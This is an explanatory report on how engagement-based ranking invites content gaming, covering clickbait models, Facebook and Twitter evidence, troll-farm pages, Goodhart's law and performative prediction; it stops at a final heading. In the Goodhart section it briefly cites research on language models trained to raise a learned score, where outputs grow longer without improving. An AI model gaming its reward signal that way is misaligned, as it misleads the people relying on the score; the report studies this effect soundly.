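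In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, the score can also rise while users become worse off, and a creator gets nothing from a user who would rather leave. Some later work returns to simpler kinds of effort to study other questions. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), creators choose only quality, and the platform decides how to spread attention, for instance by showing only the best item or choosing at random among all but the worst. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), creators adapt to the platform's estimates of what users like. Those estimates contain errors, so a creator can move closer to the estimate without moving closer to what the user likes.

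### If users cannot judge an item in advance

Creators in the model supply quality only because users won't consume an item that would leave them worse off. This assumes that users know what an item is worth before they consume it, and Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. The assumption fits clickbait poorly, because clickbait works only when readers cannot see the article before they click.

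Suppose instead that users consume whatever the platform shows them, and that the platform ranks by engagement alone. The following calculation is original to this report. A unit of engagement takes 1 unit of effort through quality and *g* through tricks, so if *g* is below 1, creators supply only tricks. With two creators and *g* at 0.5, each again puts in a random amount of effort between 0 and 1, which produces between 0 and 2 units of tricks. The winning item has no quality and an average of 1.33 units of tricks, so a user with a tolerance of 1 and a baseline of 0 loses 1.33 on average by consuming it. If tricks take no effort, creators have no reason to stop adding them, and the game has no equilibrium.

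In this version of the model, raising the gaming cost helps users. At a gaming cost of 0.9, the user's average loss shrinks to 0.74, and if tricks cost more than quality, creators switch to quality altogether. In the original model, raising the gaming cost reduces quality. To predict how gaming costs affect quality, a platform therefore needs to know how well its users can judge items beforehand.

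Real users fall between these extremes. A subscriber knows roughly what to expect from a channel she has followed for years, while a new viewer has only the title and thumbnail to go on. People also learn from bad experiences, and in the paper's YouTube example users click first and quit the platform if they end up worse off. This limits tricks somewhat, but less than in the main model. When a disappointed user quits, every creator on the platform loses a viewer, so the one who wrote the misleading title bears only a small part of the loss.

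The platform could learn from what happens after the click. Kleine Buening and colleagues study this case in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (2023). In their model, creators choose how many clicks their items attract, but an item's value after the click is fixed, and the platform has to discover it by showing the item to people. They find that creators can exploit the platform's uncertainty while it is still learning.

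Even users with perfect judgement may not act on it. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a viewer correctly predicts how a visit will go, but once he has opened the app, impulse can keep him watching videos he would rather have skipped. He decides whether to visit based on the average quality he expects. A creator can add one irresistible but worthless video to an otherwise good feed without lowering that average much, so the viewer still comes.

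The platform's behaviour in the model is also open to question. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that the platform could use predicted clicks to estimate which items a user would accept. But *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) found evidence that Democrats on X reply to posts that conflict with their values, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts. The study did not test this explanation causally.

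A platform might also show unwanted items on purpose. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that earns its money from advertising and needs creators to keep producing. The platform's best algorithm recommends some content that leaves the viewer worse off, because the exposure encourages creators to make more, which attracts further attention. This is true even if the platform knows its viewers' tastes perfectly. If the model is right, a platform may not want to enforce the rule that limits tricks in *Clickbait vs. Quality*.

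### Angry tweets and likes

Immorlica and colleagues tested one prediction, that tricks and quality rise together, on survey data from Twitter. Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the data in February 2023 and described their method in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant. The researchers also took the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, including how angry its author seemed.

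*Clickbait vs. Quality* lists 1,730 participants, while Milli and colleagues report 806. People could take part once in each of four waves, so 1,730 is probably the number of completed surveys.

For the test, Immorlica and colleagues measured tricks by the author's anger, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two orderings agree.

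| Feed | All tweets | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by engagement | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All of these correlations are positive, and all but the 0.004 are statistically significant, but they are weak. At a correlation of 0.131, a tweet's rank by anger accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in its rank by likes. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the anger scale differently, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

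The figure for all tweets in the engagement feed is higher than the figure for either political or non-political tweets alone. Political tweets in that feed were probably both angrier and more liked than the rest, which would produce a correlation between anger and likes even if the two were unrelated within each group.

Likes are a doubtful measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes from people who share it, angry tweets will have more likes even when their authors put no more work into them. The test would then find the predicted correlation even if creators supplied nothing but anger. Likes also depend on an author's follower count, and large accounts may sound more or less angry than small ones.

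In the engagement feed, likes also affect which tweets enter the sample. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* examined tweets from January and early February 2023 and found that the algorithm reduced the visibility of those without likes by about 88 per cent. A calm tweet that few people liked was unlikely to appear in the feed, whatever its quality. The chronological feed avoids this problem, and there the correlation for non-political tweets nearly disappears.

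The same survey measured what users value more directly by asking whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they had read. Their answers would combine the quality and the tricks that the model keeps separate, so they could not replace likes in this test. They can still be used to test whether engagement ranking serves users, and Milli and colleagues found that participants did not prefer the political tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for them.

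## What engagement ranking did on Facebook and Twitter

An engagement-ranked feed can fill with angry posts for several reasons. Users may want angry posts and follow the people who write them. The ranking may favor angry posts even when plenty of calmer ones are available. Or creators may have noticed that anger ranks well and started posting more of it. In the first case, feeds would be angry even without ranking. In the second, a new ranking formula could stop this immediately. In the third, the change would take longer to reverse because creators would also have to change their habits.

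An experiment that gives some users a different feed can measure selection, because everybody's feed draws on the same stock of posts. It shows little about supply, since no publisher will change its output for a few thousand readers in a study. The best evidence on supply comes from changes a platform made for all users at once, as Facebook did in January 2018.

### Facebook's points for comments and shares

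Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passively consumed videos and articles. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and predicted people would spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reviewed. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave.

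Facebook called its new goal "meaningful social interactions" and measured it in points. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Before those multipliers, four significant comments outweighed a hundred likes, even if the comments were insults.

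In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were the ones that spread. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people supposedly say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. If half of the comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 240,000 likes. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble spreading. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

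BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, so he had a commercial reason to complain. But political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that 80 per cent of its posts were negative, up from half, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks but used what worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

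These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has turned nasty has a motive to blame the algorithm. Still, parties in several countries described the same adjustment, even though it was unflattering to admit. In Spain, the digital risk firm Constella Intelligence found that the share of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and social issues rose by 43 per cent over 15 months. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed the ranking.

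Facebook's own measures gave mixed results. In the summer of 2018, many users said in its surveys that the quality of their feeds had fallen. Tests that August showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Data scientists warned in memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

They also proposed remedies, including reducing the extra credit the formula gave a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for civic and health topics. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced interaction.

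In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for such topics. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers what happened to news afterwards.

Backstrom also said that people will find ways to exploit any optimised system, and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair point, but the parties' claim was narrower and concerned only what they posted. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) reported that Nick Clegg, Facebook's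 vice-president for global affairs, accused the Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations" in its investigations.

### Pages that copied proven posts

In October 2019 Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook, wrote an internal report on troll farms, groups that run networks of pages to spread provocative content. MIT Technology Review later obtained it. *Facebook's fake troll farm Christians* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2021), a summary of the magazine's story, reports that people in Kosovo and Macedonia were running about 15,000 pages with mostly American audiences, which together reached 140 million US users a month. Three quarters of the people who saw the content followed none of the pages, according to *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election* (Menczer, 2021).

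Troll farms ran all of the top 15 pages for Christian Americans and 10 of the top 15 for Black Americans. One page reached 30 million US users a month. Reach counts people regardless of how closely they read, so someone who scrolled past a single post may count as much as a daily reader.

The pages found posts that had already drawn high engagement and republished them as their own. Unlike a new post, a copied one had already done well with similar readers. The pages did not need to buy likes, because real users reacted to the copy much as they had to the original. When users commented on or reshared a post, Facebook showed it to their friends. Sydney Business Insights gives this as one way the content reached people who had never followed the pages.

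Visible popularity can then help a copy spread. Menczer's laboratory built Fakey, a game that imitates a news feed, and found that players liked or shared articles from low-credibility sources more often when they could see that many others had done so.

Copying alone is not clearly gaming, since a copied joke is as funny as the original to someone who has not seen it. But some pages from Kosovo also deceived their readers. Popular Information's *Huge "Police Lives Matter" Facebook page run from Kosovo* describes a page, run by three people there, that posed as the work of American police officers, with posts about a first shift with a police dog. In August 2019 the page announced that a deputy named Farrah Turner had just died, less than three weeks after a shooting that had actually happened the previous October. The false date presumably drew more sympathy than the accurate one would have.

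The motive was often money. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Kosovo Blue Lives Takedown* judged one cluster of pro-police pages to be mainly a business, because its posts so often linked to a sensational website that carried ads. Allen also worried about politics. He saw signs that the troll farms had been in contact with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that had targeted the same groups of Americans in 2016.

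Most of the pages' audience had not chosen to follow them, so their reach depended heavily on what Facebook chose to show people. Users' interest still mattered, because the ranking responded to genuine reactions. Allen recommended a measure of authority like Google's, which judges a page partly by its links with other good pages. That would have hurt anonymous pages that copied content, although search spammers have long known how to get links too.

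Facebook said that it had already been investigating these topics when Allen wrote his report, and that it had acted against inauthentic groups. MIT Technology Review found five of the pages still active in 2021. Allen left Facebook the month he wrote the report, partly because he felt that its leaders had ignored his research, according to the former employee who supplied the report.

### What Twitter's ranking added to users' own choices

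Milli and colleagues, whose survey also found the correlation between anger and likes, compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with what users would have seen without the ranking, a chronological feed from the accounts they followed. The comparison therefore accounts for any taste for angry tweets that users showed by following angry accounts. Participants judged tweets from both feeds in a random order.

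The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers varied within the chronological feed.

| Participants' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| How angry the author seemed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| How angry the tweet made them | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether they wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

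The engagement feed also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24), and its tweets left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). The results were similar when the researchers had the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, judge the tweets' tone and politics.

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, so the political tweets that held their attention were not the ones they said they wanted. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry, but hostility towards the other side was about as common as before. Most of the improvement came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The exercise could not show what people would have chosen from a wider supply, because each person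 had only about twenty tweets to choose from and about half of those had already been picked for engagement.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict among posts from accounts that users followed. They used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared them with the stated values of 715 American users. The values common in those accounts' posts correlated positively with the users' own (0.30), but the values the ranking promoted correlated slightly negatively (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans. Likes and reposts agreed with the values of both groups, but replies, which X weights heavily, agreed much less.

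Neither study could measure how ranking changed what people posted. Twitter had been ranking tweets for years by 2023, so users had had time to learn which kinds ranked well. If their tweets had become angrier as a result, the chronological feed would have become angrier too, and the comparison would have missed that part of the effect. The participants in the Milli study were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

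### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Researchers can isolate the effect of selection more cleanly if they write the ranking themselves, which is possible on Bluesky, a social network much like Twitter. A team led by William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that moral outrage and political content were about 37 per cent more common in the engagement feed than in a chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more common after it. Another feed limited the influence of extreme and very prolific accounts. Its users saw less outrage than those with the engagement feed and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more.

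Angrier feeds don't always change people's opinions. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Engagement fell, but the researchers detected no change in political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest a reason. In 2023 they paid 4,965 X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Turning the ranking on moved people towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, but turning it off had no effect on opinions, as in the Meta study.

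People who turned the ranking on started following more conservative activists. Those who turned it off kept the accounts they already followed, so finding no effect from switching a ranking off does not prove that it never had one. This explanation is uncertain, because people who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment may react differently from those who had not. Neither turning the ranking on nor turning it off affected polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

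In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. People whose feeds pushed these posts far down for a week felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while people who saw more of them felt about 2.5 degrees colder.

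Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement when hostile posts were hidden, though engagement should have fallen if users had a strong appetite for hostility. Hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than moderate ones. But the study was too small to settle the matter. The reshare rate was 1.07 per cent among people who saw extra hostile posts and 0.52 per cent in the control group, and even that difference could have been chance.

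In a larger experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The rankings favoured constructive posts, credible news or content likely to appeal to both parties. The effects were small. On average, the rankings cut use of Facebook by 22 seconds a day and of Reddit by 12, but raised use of X by 19. They also narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

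The result for X suggests that its ranking was not already showing users whatever would keep them there longest. Hostile content may still increase engagement, and Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment as causal evidence that toxic content draws more of it.

### Whether creators followed the ranking

Ranking may change what ordinary users post by changing what they think is normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants, in which a simulated engagement feed showed people a disproportionate amount of moral and emotional political content. Participants overestimated how common it was to post such content, and this was linked to a stronger intention to post it themselves. On Bluesky, however, two months of a real engagement feed produced no significant change in what people posted, liked or shared. The results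 may differ because stating an intention in a simulation takes no effort, and because most people on Bluesky don't depend on their reach for a living.

Publishers often adapt to what Facebook's ranking rewards. The Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change*, based on interviews with 21 people at 12 European newspapers and broadcasters, found that Facebook's frequent changes frustrated many of these organizations. They still concentrated their social media resources on Facebook, so they had good reason to adapt.

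It is harder to prove that a particular ranking change caused them to adapt. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages that found a shift in the Republicans' favour towards the end of 2018, but the researchers said they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm. *The institutional impacts of algorithmic distribution*, which followed Australian news outlets through the same change, found that its effects were diffuse and drew no causal conclusions.

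Facebook got a more encouraging result when it changed its ranking in December 2013 and August 2014 to show people more quality news. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs found that German newspapers changed what they posted in response, and the political viewpoints in each paper's posts became less concentrated by about half a standard deviation.

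## Why a score says less about quality once people aim at it

When newspapers and political parties adapt their posts to a ranking, the engagement those posts receive no longer means what it did when the platform chose its weights. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that a pattern found in data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it". People usually quote a later wording of Goodhart's law, that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Neither wording explains how the collapse happens or how far it goes.

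### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its statistical link to the goal.

The simplest form of this problem, called regressional, affects every inexact measure. An item can score highly because it is good or because it is lucky, so a platform that picks the highest scores picks partly for luck. For example, the new photos that do best in a trial on 200 viewers will on average have been lucky.

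Extremal failure happens when a pattern holds for ordinary items but not for extreme ones. Among ten-minute videos, people may watch the better ones for longer. But the videos with the longest viewing times on the site may be recordings of rain that people leave playing overnight.

In causal failure, the platform intervenes on the proxy and breaks its link to quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained to raise a learned score, gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better only because informative answers take more words. A shop that noticed the same pattern in its reviews and required at least 200 words would get longer reviews with no more information in them.

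Adversarial failure is the only one of the four mechanisms that needs a second party with different goals. In a story that may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Creators do much the same when they pad videos because the platform rewards watch time. They can also exploit the other mechanisms, for instance by uploading fifty near-identical videos in the hope that one does well by chance, or by making a ten-hour recording of rain.

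*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of an earlier version of this scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one has little to do with the original law. The second objection matters for rankings because their decay gets worse as people adapt, which makes it an adversarial effect. Luck also inflates the winners' scores, but that inflation is there from the first day and doesn't grow as people study the rules.

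### How much information gaming destroys

A small model shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that each item's score *S* is its quality *Q* plus its gaming *G*. The two are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves). Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and gaming a standard deviation of *s*. Then

$$\text{corr}(S,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}} \qquad \text{average quality of the top 1\%}=\frac{2.67}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

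If the platform can rank items by quality itself, the best 1 per cent lie an average of 2.67 standard deviations above the mean.

| Standard deviation of gaming | Correlation of score with quality | Average quality of the top 1% | Average gaming in the top 1% | Chance that the higher-scoring of two random items is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 85% |
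| 1 | 0.71 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 65% |

A small amount of gaming does little harm. When the standard deviation of gaming is twice that of quality, items in the top 1 per cent owe four fifths of their score to gaming. Their quality is still 1.2 standard deviations above average, so users are better off with this ranking than with a random one if the tricks do no harm in themselves.

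That reassurance depends on the error following a bell curve (a normal distribution). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum and finds only a weak Goodhart effect in that case. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors can be common enough, compared with extreme values of the goal, that the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Gaming can plausibly produce such errors, because a bot network can multiply an article's likes a thousandfold, far more than anyone could improve its quality.

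Suppose that bots add 20 points to the scores of 10 items out of 10,000, regardless of quality, and nobody manipulates the other scores. The correlation between score and quality is still high, at about 0.85. But the ten boosted items take the first ten places with only average quality, while the next ninety have a mean quality of 2.7. A platform that checked only the overall correlation would miss the damage at the top of the list, where most people look.

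In all these examples, the damage comes from some creators gaming the score more than others. If every creator adds exactly 5 points, the order stays the same and the correlation with quality is still 1. The creators have wasted their effort, but none can stop alone without falling behind. A platform can therefore have a lot of gaming and almost no decay. A free tool that gives every website the same tricks could even restore some of the score's information about quality, by removing the advantage of those who already knew them.

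### Muddled information

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models such differences. Each person in the model has a natural action, which she would take if nobody were judging her, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily she can go beyond it. Observers see only the result. Two restaurants may both have 4.6 stars, one because people like the food and the other because the owner is good at getting reviews. As the reward for a high rating grows, ratings reflect the owner's gaming ability more and the food less.

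The theory also implies that one observer's use of a signal can make it less informative for another. If a travel site starts ranking restaurants by their stars on another company's review site, the stars become more valuable to restaurant owners, who game them harder. The review site's own users then learn less from them.

A score's correlation with quality depends on whether better or worse creators game more. If gaming varies as much as quality and is unrelated to it, the score's correlation with quality is 0.71, as in the table. If gaming and quality have a correlation of 0.5, so that better creators tend to game more, the score's correlation with quality rises to 0.87. If they have a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.50. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a negative correlation plausible for online sellers, since sellers unscrupulous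 enough to buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products.

That second paper applies the theory to search rankings and product reviews with a simple formula:

$$\text{score}=q+m\,w\,\gamma$$

Here *q* is quality, *γ* is the creator's gaming ability, and *m* is how easily creators can manipulate the data. The platform chooses *w*, how strongly a creator's reward responds to the score. Doubling *w* doubles the spread of gaming, so the amount of gaming in the table depends partly on the platform's choice.

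### A game of two moves

A platform that expects gaming can allow for it in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between Jury, who accepts or rejects people, and Contestant, who wants to be accepted.

1. Jury publishes a rule.
2. Contestant reads the rule and changes his data if the change is worth its cost.

Jury wants a decision that is correct for Contestant's original data. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he will make any change that gets him accepted and costs less than 2. In the paper's example, the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this number to select pupils, parents could raise it by filling the attic with books that nobody reads.

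A jury can respond to gaming by raising the cut-off. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which contestants with 50 points or more deserve to pass. If every contestant can add up to two points by gaming, a cut-off of 50 becomes inaccurate, but a cut-off of 52 restores perfect accuracy because only those who deserve to pass can reach it. However, someone with an honest 50 now has to game to pass, just as a careful journalist may need a sensational headline to keep her place in a feed.

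Raising the cut-off works because everybody can add the same number of points. When some people can add more than others, the information is muddled again. If someone with an honest score of 48 can add five points and someone with an honest score of 51 can add only one, they can reach 53 and 52, so no cut-off will pass the second person and fail the first.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute nearly optimal rules when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of a change is the value of where Contestant ends up minus the value of where he started. Books fit this description, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

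The researchers also tested the approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer loses money by removing a link to malware, for example, so they could estimate what each disguise would cost. Their classifier beat a standard one even when those estimates were quite inaccurate and spammers gamed only a little. They used real spam but modelled how spammers would respond to the classifier instead of observing it.

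### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Jury publishes one rule and the game ends, whereas a platform keeps retraining as people adapt. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, is about models that change the data they predict. Write *θ* for the model, *D*(*θ*) for the data people produce once the platform uses that model, and *ℓ* for the model's error on one piece of data *z*. Two kinds of model are of special interest:

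$$\text{stable: } \theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(\theta;z) \qquad\quad \text{optimal: } \theta_O=\arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(\theta;z)$$

A stable model is the best one for the data that results from its use, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error after people have responded to it. The two can differ because retraining alone doesn't account for how people would behave under another model.

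In an example using Frankel and Kartik's formula, quality and gaming ability each have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated, and *m* is 1. The platform estimates how much quality rises with each extra point of score and uses that estimate as its weight *w*. Before anyone games the score, the right weight is 1. Once creators respond to a weight *w*, the best estimate from the new data is 1/(1 + *w*²), which is 0.5 when *w* is 1. Creators game less at this lower weight, so the next estimate rises to 0.8. They then game more, and the following estimate falls to 0.61. The weight eventually settles at the stable point, 0.68, which is higher than the optimal weight of 0.59.

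| Weight | Correlation of score with quality | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no allowance for gaming) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (stable) | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (optimal) | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0 (score ignored) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A platform that doesn't account for gaming does no better here than one that ignores the score. Retraining recovers most of the loss, and the optimal weight removes about a tenth of the remaining error. The correlation in the last row is perfect because the score brings no reward there, so nobody games it.

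Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if people don't respond too strongly. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, write the condition as

$$\frac{L\beta}{\alpha}<1$$

*L* is how far the data moves when the model changes by one unit. *β* limits how fast the slope of the error changes when the model or the data changes. *α* measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, so a high *α* means few models fit the data nearly as well as the best one. If the ratio is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable point, and the theorem guarantees that there is only one.

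If creators respond more strongly, retraining may never settle. In the example above, if *m* is 3 instead of 1, the new estimate is 1/(1 + 9*w*²). The weight falls from 1 to 0.1, jumps to 0.92, and eventually alternates between 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is low, creators stop gaming and the score becomes informative, so the platform raises the weight and the gaming resumes. A weight of 0.40 would stay the same after retraining, but here each retraining overshoots it.

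With a single weight, the platform can fix this by moving only halfway to each new estimate, which takes the weight from 1 to 0.55, 0.41 and 0.40. No comparable fix is known for models with many weights. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when the ratio is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model to matching precision can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, which nobody expects to be solvable efficiently. The platform could force the ratio below 1 by penalising large weights, which raises *α*, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the stable models worth having.

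These are worst-case results, and they don't imply that real feeds cycle. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that retraining is guaranteed to settle only if all the theorem's assumptions hold. Neural networks such as X's Phoenix generally violate one of them, because their error doesn't curve upward from a single best setting. Even a ranking that does settle may have lost much of its information, as happens at the stable weight in the example.

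### Does every known ranking have to decay?

Goodhart's law is often taken to mean that any ranking will decay once people know how it works. The full argument needs five premises.

1. The platform ranks by a proxy that creators can raise without raising quality.
2. Creators know what raises it, or can work it out.
3. A higher rank is worth more to them than the tricks cost.
4. Creators differ in how much they game, and the better gamers are not the better creators.
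5. The platform relies on the proxy as much as its latest data seems to justify.

If all five are true, the proxy loses some of its information. In Frankel and Kartik's model, every stable weight involves some loss as long as gaming ability varies at all. The loss need not be total. In the example above, the correlation falls only from 1 to 0.83 once the weight has settled, whereas Hardt and colleagues write that Goodhart's law suggests a publicly known classifier's accuracy "vanishes". In *CHASE*, a simulation of repeated competition for rank, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) found that the alignment between quality and ranking fell in all six subject areas but stayed above zero.

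Keeping the rule secret is the obvious way to make the second premise false, but Hardt and colleagues note that information can leak and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

**Signals that are hard to fake.** The third premise fails if a signal is too hard to fake. As manipulation gets harder in Frankel and Kartik's model, the optimal weight rises back towards 1. A review site can make faking harder by accepting ratings only from paying customers, since a seller then has to buy his own product for every false rating. A signal can also work if it is hard to raise only for bad creators. Frankel and Kartik cite a standard result in economics that if each further increase in the signal takes less effort or money for better types, the signal can reveal everyone's type exactly, even if everyone exaggerates. Return visits may come close to this, because a channel that people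 already enjoy needs less effort to bring them back.

Making a proxy harder to game can increase gaming where scores set prices or payments, as Gans and Kominers (2026) show in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*. If most of the variation in a metric comes from gaming, a small improvement makes the market trust the metric much more, which raises the reward for whatever gaming is still possible. A programme that pays creators according to their scores resembles this case. Where scores decide who gets a fixed number of places, much as in a feed with 35 slots, making the proxy harder to game always reduces average gaming.

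**Gaming that helps.** The fourth premise fails if better creators also put more effort into their rank. *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings* models websites that spend money on rank without improving their pages. Under certain conditions, some of this spending improves the ranking and leaves visitors more satisfied. This could happen if the search engine underrates a good site by mistake, and the site spends more to correct the error because it gains more from each visitor.

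The first premise fails if the effort that raises the proxy also improves the content, as it does for Kleinberg and Raghavan's student when studying is the best option. In slides for their second paper, Frankel and Kartik note that a platform should then put more weight on the signal, since a stronger incentive now produces something useful. The logic can reverse completely if the platform wants to reward the gaming ability itself. An employer might want to reward it if the skill that raises a test score also helps on the job. Readers seem less likely to benefit from a website's skill at search optimisation.

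**Deliberate underweighting.** A platform can also reject the last premise and rely on the proxy less than its data seems to justify, as with the weight of 0.59 in the example. Near the stable point, a small cut in the weight barely affects how well the platform uses the data it has, but noticeably reduces gaming and so improves the data. The gain is modest in the example but can be very large in others. If the worst sellers are also the best at gaming, the stable weight can be almost useless when the optimal one is almost perfect.

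To do this in a feed, the platform would have to shift weight from easily gamed signals to others, or reduce the extra attention that a higher rank brings. Multiplying every score by 0.59 wouldn't be enough, because it would leave the order unchanged.

The platform would also have to keep the lower weight when new data seems to favor a higher one. At a weight of 0.59, creators game less, and a new estimate from the logs is 0.74. An engineer who tested a higher weight on a few users for a week would probably see better results, because creators would not yet have responded. Automatic retraining makes the same mistake because it always fits the latest data. X retrains its prediction models but sets its weights by hand, so it would have to use those weights to carry out any commitment to underweight a signal.

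## What repeated competition for rank does to content

The models so far assume that creators learn what raises a score. Researchers can watch creators try to do this in a ranking contest, where several authors each write a short document for the same search query, see how a hidden formula ranked everyone's work, and revise their own document for the next round. The researchers get a record of every revision and the ranking that prompted it. The open web offers no such record because, as Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *CSP*, pages change for many reasons unrelated to rank.

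### Students who copied the winner

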